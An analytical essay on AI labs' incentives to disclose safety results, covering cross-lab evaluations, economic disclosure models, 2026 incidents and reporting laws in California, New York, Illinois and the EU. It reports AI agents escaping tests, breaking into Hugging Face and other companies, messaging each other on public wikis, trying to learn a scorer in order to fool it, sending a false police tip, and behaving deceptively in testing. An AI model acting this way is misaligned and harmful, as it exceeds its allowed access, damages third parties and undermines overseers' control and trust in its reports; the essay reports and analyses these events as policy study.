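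PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that every model Anthropic tested except o3 showed some sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

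The GPT-4.1 result shows how a rival can fill a gap in another lab's disclosure. OpenAI released the model without a system card, and four months later Anthropic published evidence of its weaknesses. Anthropic could gain customers if OpenAI's models looked bad, so its favourable results for o3 and o4-mini are more convincing than they would be from OpenAI. Anthropic also had reason to be careful, because OpenAI could check the tests and was publishing its own findings about Claude.

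But the two companies agreed to this exercise, and OpenAI presented it as an example of labs working together, so it doesn't show that competition alone would have produced the same evidence. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late for customers who had to decide at launch. If labs tested each other regularly, they might also learn to go easy on a rival that could retaliate in its next report.

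### When a lab's rival is the audience

A lab may also publish a result to influence its rivals. Jansen and Pollak (2014) studied pairs of competing firms that could share information about market demand. They found, in theory and in a laboratory experiment, that firms often disclose selectively to influence a competitor's decisions. An AI lab could similarly emphasise evidence of danger, hoping a rival will slow down.

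*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs, each with a private system that may warn it of an approaching danger. Each lab then decides whether to fund a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The other lab may not believe an alarming report, because it knows the report might be an attempt to hold it back.

Selective disclosure makes this distrust worse. If a lab runs four tests and shares only the most frightening result, a rival that suspects this will discount its warnings, including the honest ones. Labs in the model can also get stuck waiting for very strong evidence before acting, because each fears losing its place in the race. Even a convincing warning may then fail to make them act together.

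Even labs that believe a warning may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the labs more worried, but the reward for winning stays the same, so they don't slow down. They may even speed up, depending on how each lab compares itself with its rival. In this model, a disaster slows the race only if it leads to measures that change what the labs stand to gain or lose, such as making them liable for the harm they cause.

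In the early-warning model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that labs can test each other's released models. But the most urgent warnings are likely to concern unreleased models, which a lab has strong commercial reasons not to let a competitor examine.

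## Incident disclosures at AI labs in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By mid-October, Anthropic, Meta and Google had made similar admissions, and outsiders had found other incidents that no lab had reported. These events are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether one lab's disclosure of bad news forces its rivals to disclose theirs, because the labs were running similar tests and four of them used the same outside testing company, Irregular. California's incident-reporting law has a gap for cases like these, so the labs mostly decided for themselves what to publish.

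Most of these incidents happened while labs were testing or training models, and a lab can publish, delay or withhold a report of an incident just as it can a test score.

| Made public | What happened | Who found it | How long the lab had known | What the lab left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which reported a break-in on 16 July | One day, but related warnings went back to May | The earlier warnings and the use of accounts on other services |
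| 30 July | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems, starting in April | Anthropic | Six days | The victims' names and most of the transcripts |
| 5 August | A Meta model broke into another company's systems | Irregular, and then the press | About a week | The victim's name |
| 6 August | Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment but hacked nobody | Frontier Security, a research firm | Unknown | Moonshot did not immediately comment |
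| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the Hugging Face break-in | Already public | Five weeks | The instructions OpenAI gave the models |
| September | OpenAI's models had exchanged messages on public wikis and, in May, attacked the software library RubyGems | Independent researchers | Unknown | OpenAI had not disclosed the RubyGems attack |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May | Irregular, and then the press | About seven weeks | Everything, until a newspaper asked |
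| September | OpenAI's models had used US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI, while the research lab Transluce found a failed attack on another government site | Unknown | Unclear |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own researchers | Unknown | Its public explanation was general |
| Around the start of October | Unidentified AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government site in May and June | Transluce | No lab has accepted responsibility | OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings |
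| 9 October | Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to a police website and submitted forms to a government one | Apparently Anthropic | Unknown, but the tip dated from 18 July | The name of the government site |

### What OpenAI knew before its first statement

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not yet know whose system it was.

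OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents, AI models that work through tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, by late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline, then resumed testing two days later. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

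OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident within a day of learning that it was responsible. It probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

The first statement was incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used accounts on four other services. The original statement didn't mention the warnings in May and June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) pointed out that neither company had said what customer data, if any, was exposed. OpenAI also seems to have misjudged what its models were trying to do. It said they were looking for the answers to a hacking test, but METR later found that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. A lab may therefore leave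 some facts out of an early statement because it doesn't know them yet.

### Why bad news might come in clusters

In the competition models described earlier, labs decide without first seeing a rival's bad news. Other economists have studied what happens when one firm's announcement, or other public news, comes first.

*Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridhar, 1995) assumes that if one firm in an industry has received private news, the others probably have too. An announcement by one firm therefore makes silence from the rest more suspicious. In the earlier example of uncertain possession, suppose customers think there is a 20% chance that a lab knows how its models behave when they get out of a test. The lab then withholds any result below 0.47. If a rival's announcement raises that chance to 90%, the threshold falls to 0.24, so labs with results between 0.24 and 0.47 publish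 them, while labs with worse results still say nothing.

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a firm that chooses when to publish. Suppose a lab with a mediocre result is rated 50 while it stays silent and would be rated 40 if it published. The lab waits, because good news about the industry might raise the rating of silent labs to 60. If bad news instead lowers that rating to 35, the lab publishes at once. Bad news therefore prompts labs to release more bad news, while good news delays its release. The example assumes that customers judge a lab that publishes by its own record, so a rival's failure doesn't lower its rating.

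A rival's bad news can also reduce the penalty for publishing. The first lab to admit that its models hacked someone gets most of the attention, and later ones can compare themselves with it. In the simple model where publishing carries a penalty, labs withhold results below twice that penalty. If the penalty is 0.2 for the first lab and 0.1 for later ones, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

### Four labs and one testing company

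Irregular ran hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real systems during these tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular considers the four cases a single issue and says it told the labs in late July. Anthropic had found its own cases by then.

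The four labs had similar bad news at about the same time. Anthropic published its disclosure on 30 July. OpenAI followed on 5 August, and Meta confirmed its incident the same day, after reporters had learned of it. Google waited until 18 September.

Google's silence is the strongest evidence in the sequence against unraveling. By early August, three rivals had admitted to the same problem. Customers could also have learned from Huxiu's *硅谷模型厂正在比谁的Agent更能闯祸，背后全是营销剧本* (2026), a Chinese commentary published on 10 August, that Google DeepMind was a client of Irregular. Dye and Sridhar's theory implies that Google should have come under suspicion and then published.

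Google's incidents were also relatively mild. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Willison's (2026) blog tracking these incidents, Google said that Gemini stopped each time it worked out that it had reached a real company. One of Anthropic's models had carried on. Google used the mildness as a reason not to publish, although a lab whose incidents are milder than its rivals' should be keen to disclose them before customers imagine something worse. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company didn't think the hacks required public disclosure.

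There is also little sign that outsiders suspected Google. When Meta's incident came out in August, Willison joked that Gemini needed to catch up with its rivals. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the few labs that hadn't disclosed a lapse. Some people may have taken its silence to mean it had nothing to disclose.

In August, Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* listed similar incidents, but only at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It listed none at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which may have had no incidents, not looked for any, or not disclosed them.

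Moonshot's case is different, because Frontier Security was testing a model that anyone can download, and Moonshot may have known nothing about the test beforehand. The Next Web (2026) reports that Kimi K3 cheated on the test but didn't hack another company. Moonshot's failure to comment immediately is therefore weak evidence about whether it hides its own results.

### How one disclosure led another lab to look

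OpenAI's statement led directly to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic says the announcement prompted it to begin searching its own records on 23 July. It checked 141,006 test runs, found six in which a model had broken into real systems, and grouped them into three incidents. It told Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July. The two victims it reached before publishing hadn't noticed anything.

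In the clustering theories, a rival's announcement prompts a lab to release news it already has. But Anthropic says it didn't know about these incidents, some of them three months old, until it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement. The announcement therefore led to new information as well as a new disclosure. Anthropic's search may also have prompted Irregular to check the tests it ran for the other labs, since Irregular notified those labs within days, but the public accounts don't establish that.

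Anthropic looked for bad news even though it was likely to feel obliged to publish what it found, which is a more hopeful result than Matthews and Postlewaite's model would suggest. It also encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews, which makes it harder for them to say later that nobody thought of checking.

Anthropic also had the advantage of disclosing second, because it could compare its incidents with OpenAI's, while OpenAI had no earlier admission to compare against. Anthropic explained that its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. It also said that its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but admitted that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

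### Publishing before somebody else does

A lab may disclose an incident mainly because it expects to be caught. Suppose a lab would lose $3 million in business if it announced an incident, and $10 million if someone else did. Announcing it makes financial sense if the chance of exposure is above 30%. Before July, few people were looking for traces of AI agents on other companies' systems. OpenAI's statement showed people what to look for, which raised the chance of exposure for every lab.

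Most of the timing fits this explanation. OpenAI identified itself when Hugging Face was already close to naming it. Its admission about Irregular appeared on 5 August, the same day Willison logged a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on attacks during the institute's own tests. The institute had found 19 cases of unsanctioned activity on the live internet, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5 but a few by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's post also covered those tests.

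Press reporting prompted Meta and Google to disclose their incidents. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident, and Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that the company blamed an error by its testing partner. Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. These cases are better evidence that exposure leads labs to disclose than that labs disclose because they anticipate exposure.

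Outsiders kept finding incidents involving OpenAI even after it had published a long report. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had spent weeks exchanging messages on public wikis. A few days later, three of the same researchers revealed the May attack on RubyGems. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and found edits and failed attacks by OpenAI's agents. Outsiders discovered these cases from traces left on the affected sites, although OpenAI had the best records of what its agents had done.

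ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, describes two disclosures made on the same day. OpenAI said that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways, and that it had found no sign of a breach. Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have known Transluce's report was coming, but two groups investigating the same events could also have finished at the same time.

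Transluce said the attempted attacks on Library and Archives Canada resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it didn't confidently attribute them to the company. It reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt, and OpenAI later briefed Canadian officials.

Fear of exposure explains Anthropic's disclosures less well. Nobody is known to have been close to discovering its hacks in July, although by the time it published, it had told Irregular and two of the victims. In October, it disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it might never have come to light. But by then researchers were searching the web for agent activity, and Anthropic could reasonably have expected someone to find more.

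Even that report was selective. Anthropic said its agents had submitted forms to a government website but didn't name the site. The New York Times, which Willison quotes, learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic may have had a security reason for leaving out the name, but the omission made the incident sound less serious.

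### Incidents as advertising

When an AI model hacks a system, the hack is evidence of both poor containment and the model's skill. Huxiu's commentary argues that labs exploited this by presenting security failures as proof of how powerful their models were. It says OpenAI emphasised ability, Anthropic emphasised responsibility, and Meta emphasised its distance from the error. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* also raises the question of whether Anthropic's disclosure was marketing.

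OpenAI's wording supports this suspicion. It called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and invited security teams to apply for special access to its models. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the incident as "extremely sci-fi". A buyer choosing an AI model for security work could read these statements as a recommendation of OpenAI's models.

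A desire for publicity explains how the labs worded their disclosures better than it explains why they published them. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could influence how people saw it but couldn't keep it quiet. Google could have advertised three successful hacks but didn't. Anthropic said its models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which is poor advertising for a model's hacking skill.

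Publishing also carried legal and political risks. Ahmed Ghappour, a law professor quoted by Huxiu, thinks switching off a model's safeguards for a test could strengthen a negligence case, and he would not hesitate to sue on a victim's behalf. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

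Huxiu also argues that frightening stories help big labs win rules that keep out smaller rivals. It cites the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's statement and would let the government order an emergency shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it wouldn't burden small rivals until they reached that size.

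### What the August reports added

Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, added to the pressure on OpenAI for a fuller account by publishing detailed technical findings in late July. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were also pressing OpenAI to say more. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what its models had done.

METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on the attack on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement had included almost none of this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report still left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents and any computer code.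 The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's report disappointing on safety culture and decision-making, and thought the outside report far more revealing.

OpenAI limited the investigators' work to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI's response to the incident was also outside their scope. They could publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and had to paraphrase the rest.

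METR also writes that it knew a critical report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but a lab that can choose whether to let investigators in may influence what they write without asking for any changes.

The famous incidents are only some of the known ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let outsiders lead or review investigations into the worst ones. A regular count would help distinguish a lab with few incidents from one that rarely reports them.

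### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said the model was much better at completing tasks but also behaved in unauthorised ways. The Wall Street Journal reported that tests had found more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

Outsiders couldn't have discovered these problems by testing the model, because OpenAI hadn't released it. The announcement is therefore better evidence of voluntary candour than an admission about a hack that left traces on someone else's servers. OpenAI also gave up whatever it would have earned from an October launch, which is a lot to lose for good publicity.

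OpenAI would have had to explain somehow why the model had not launched, and the explanation it gave was flattering. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". Customers learned that the model fell short of that bar but not by how much.

Labs normally publish system cards when they release a model, so a lab that cancels a release because of its evaluation results has no routine occasion to publish them. More alarming results make a release less likely, so the public is also less likely to see them in full.

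## What reporting laws require and what they have changed

A lab that decides not to release a model can usually keep the test results to itself unless a law requires disclosure. Mandatory reporting, a legal duty to give safety information to the public or to an authority, now covers frontier labs in California and the European Union. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

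### Four laws compared

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define frontier models and catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The EU's AI Act sets broader duties than these three state laws, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act.

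| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who has to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
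| Tests | Those in the developer's own safety framework | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | Model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| What the public gets | The framework and, by release, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to manage risks |
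| What only an authority gets | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Much as in New York | The fuller framework and model report, incident reports and whatever else the Commission demands |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
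| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets, security, public safety and legal reasons, with an explanation | As in California | As in California, but auditors see the originals | Companies can cut sensitive details from public summaries |

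New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It is weaker than the first version, with maximum penalties cut from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 7 July (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect set a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate in all three states.

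In Europe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, adds that Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they must show compliance in another way.

California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of its annual revenue, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearing $20 billion. A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be about $600 million.

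### Whether the laws make labs test

The state laws require a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses its models for catastrophic risks, and to follow it. If the framework promises a test, the lab can't skip it to avoid publishing a bad result, which removes part of the incentive not to look for one. But the laws don't specify any tests, so a lab can write a framework that promises very little.

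A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would set minimum standards for frameworks, and another bill in the same chamber deals with outside verification that a developer has followed its own framework.

The AI Act itself requires evaluations, so a company can't drop them by rewriting its framework, but it leaves companies many of the decisions that determine a score. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at the other 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% if the tester counts refusals as failures. If the tester first trains the model not to refuse, as Anthropic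 did for some of its biology tests, and the model then completes half of the tasks it had refused, it scores 55%.

OpenAI's method is cautious, and the company disclosed it. But a customer who compares one lab's 70% with another's 55% could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Martino Lena wants the EU to keep a public list of the points where labs make such choices, and to require each lab to say publicly what it chose and why. Labs could still choose different methods.

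### Missing results and flattering summaries

A published framework makes it harder for a lab to pretend that a result doesn't exist. In the model of uncertain possession, a lab withholds 41% of its results when customers are 50% sure that it ran a test, and 9% when they are 99% sure.

The rules on redaction help in the same way. Under the state laws, a lab that removes something from a required document must describe the kind of information it removed and give its reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret, so readers can see that something is missing. The lab must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later find out what was removed.

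The laws do much less about cherry-picking. They require "summaries" of assessments and results, not every score. A lab that tests its safeguards in nine settings could describe all nine in a sentence and never mention the worst score. It could break the law if the sentence were materially misleading, but the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The authorities would also have to learn about the omitted scores. SB 53 makes that a little more likely by protecting employees who report violations, though only those whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no such protection.

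SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This could expose some of the quiet weakening that Zhu found in earlier revisions. But the law doesn't require a list of changes, so a company could justify a revision in general terms and leave readers to compare the two versions themselves.

### What happens before release

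The state laws require a lab to publish its report when it releases a model, though it may publish earlier. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as a release. A lab that cancels a launch because of bad results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, never has to publish the report.

The state may learn more than the public, because large developers have to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose.

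The EU's code covers a somewhat earlier stage. A company that follows it normally sends the Commission a report on a model before putting it on the market, which must cover how the company has used the model to develop and test others. The Commission can therefore ask questions before customers have the model, but most of what it learns stays private.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, alleged that OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework. OpenAI denied the allegation.

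OpenAI had classified the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Gallagher, the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI released the model without meeting that requirement. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

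The dispute was about safeguards, not missing test results, and critics based their case on OpenAI's own system card. Such disputes could make companies less candid and lead them to write looser frameworks so there is less to violate.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that looser frameworks are a real risk. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards. Anthropic continued to publish more than the law required, but California can't enforce the many detailed promises it left out of the legal document. A company can have a good reason to leave them out, since a detailed promise that proves impractical becomes a legal liability.

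### Why SB 53 missed the July hacks

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it didn't require OpenAI to report the hack. California said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model can therefore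 break into several companies without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody gets hurt and the damage stays well below $1 billion.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted it to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

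That change would probably have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that other labs' models attacked. It would not have covered agents that leave each other messages on public websites or cheat on a test, although such behaviour was among the early warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to ask for the change, because it had already faced the consequences of disclosing its own hack and a wider law would make its rivals disclose theirs.

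The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little time to act on it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had already written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv story linked in the outlet's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The hack led to no legal notification in California, mainly because the two laws define an incident differently.

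### The first four months of enforcement in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that its AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations of a model, which may include access to its source code. California's SB 53 gives no state agency a comparable power to test a model independently.

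The office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacks after finding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

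That judgment counts against the view that labs already publish everything that matters. Both companies had written publicly about their incidents, but an authority with the power to ask for more did so. The missing information may not have been damaging, because investigators often want details that labs leave out for mundane reasons. The public can't check whether it was, because the answers went to the AI Office.

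Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), published on 5 December, cites American reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. However, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the hacks. One difficulty is that the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, while OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face.

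The office is also small. Soares counts 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding another 38 staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A lab deciding whether to answer in full will consider both the size of the fine and how likely the office is to notice a partial answer.

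### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no federal law that makes labs publish their safety evaluations. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, Gallagher writes. At the end of September, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

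Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

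A federal law could increase or reduce disclosure, depending on what replaced the state rules. Existing state laws already let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois accepts such a standard only if it also requires independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting such a standard, labs could again decide for themselves what to report.

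### Whether system cards have changed

It is too early to say how much the laws have changed system cards. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and in that time labs have also had new customers, new risks and a series of public incidents, which could have changed the cards too.

California's SB 53 should at least have changed when labs publish their safety reports. A large developer that released a new frontier model weeks before its model card, as Google and xAI did in 2025, could now face a penalty in the state. But six weeks after the law took effect, Google released an update to Deep Think without publishing a new evaluation. SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, and it lets each developer describe in its framework how it decides what counts. Google said the update ran on an older model, so the company could argue that the old evaluations were enough.

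SB 53 requires little new from companies that already published a lot. A system card that contains the required summaries satisfies the law. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025) described the bill's purpose as turning voluntary commitments into law so that all companies would face the same rules. Any effect should therefore appear mainly among companies that used to publish little. xAI's late start on extensive documentation fits this pattern, but a decision to seek business customers could also explain it.

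The EU AI Act's duties seem to have done little by themselves while nobody could enforce them. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025, the year those duties began, but this is weak evidence, partly because most of the index's indicators go beyond what the Act requires.

Researchers could learn more by comparing different parts of the same cards. SB 53 requires a lab to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require example questions or a full account of elicitation. If cards written after January 2026 improved in reporting outside evaluators' involvement but not in the other two areas, the law would be a likely reason. If all three improved equally, pressure from customers or ordinary learning would explain it better. The three researchers who graded the spring 2025 reports against the STREAM standard have already recorded much of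 the pre-2026 data for this comparison.

### What older mandates achieved

Food labels offer a cleaner test of unraveling. Until 1994, American food companies could choose whether to put nutrition labels on most products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied sales of salad dressing in New York supermarkets before and after labels became compulsory. Beforehand, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones didn't. Shoppers could have guessed that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but fat content still varied a good deal among the unlabelled dressings. Once all dressings had labels, the fattiest ones lost a significant share of the market.

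If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the law would have changed very little. Salad dressing is also an easy case for voluntary disclosure, because a laboratory can measure fat cheaply and nobody needs to hide the result from attackers. Voluntary disclosure by AI labs is likely to leave out more.

Restaurants in Los Angeles County began receiving hygiene grades of A, B or C to display in their windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found a similar fall in admissions in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Southern California had a large salmonella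 outbreak just before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen without them.

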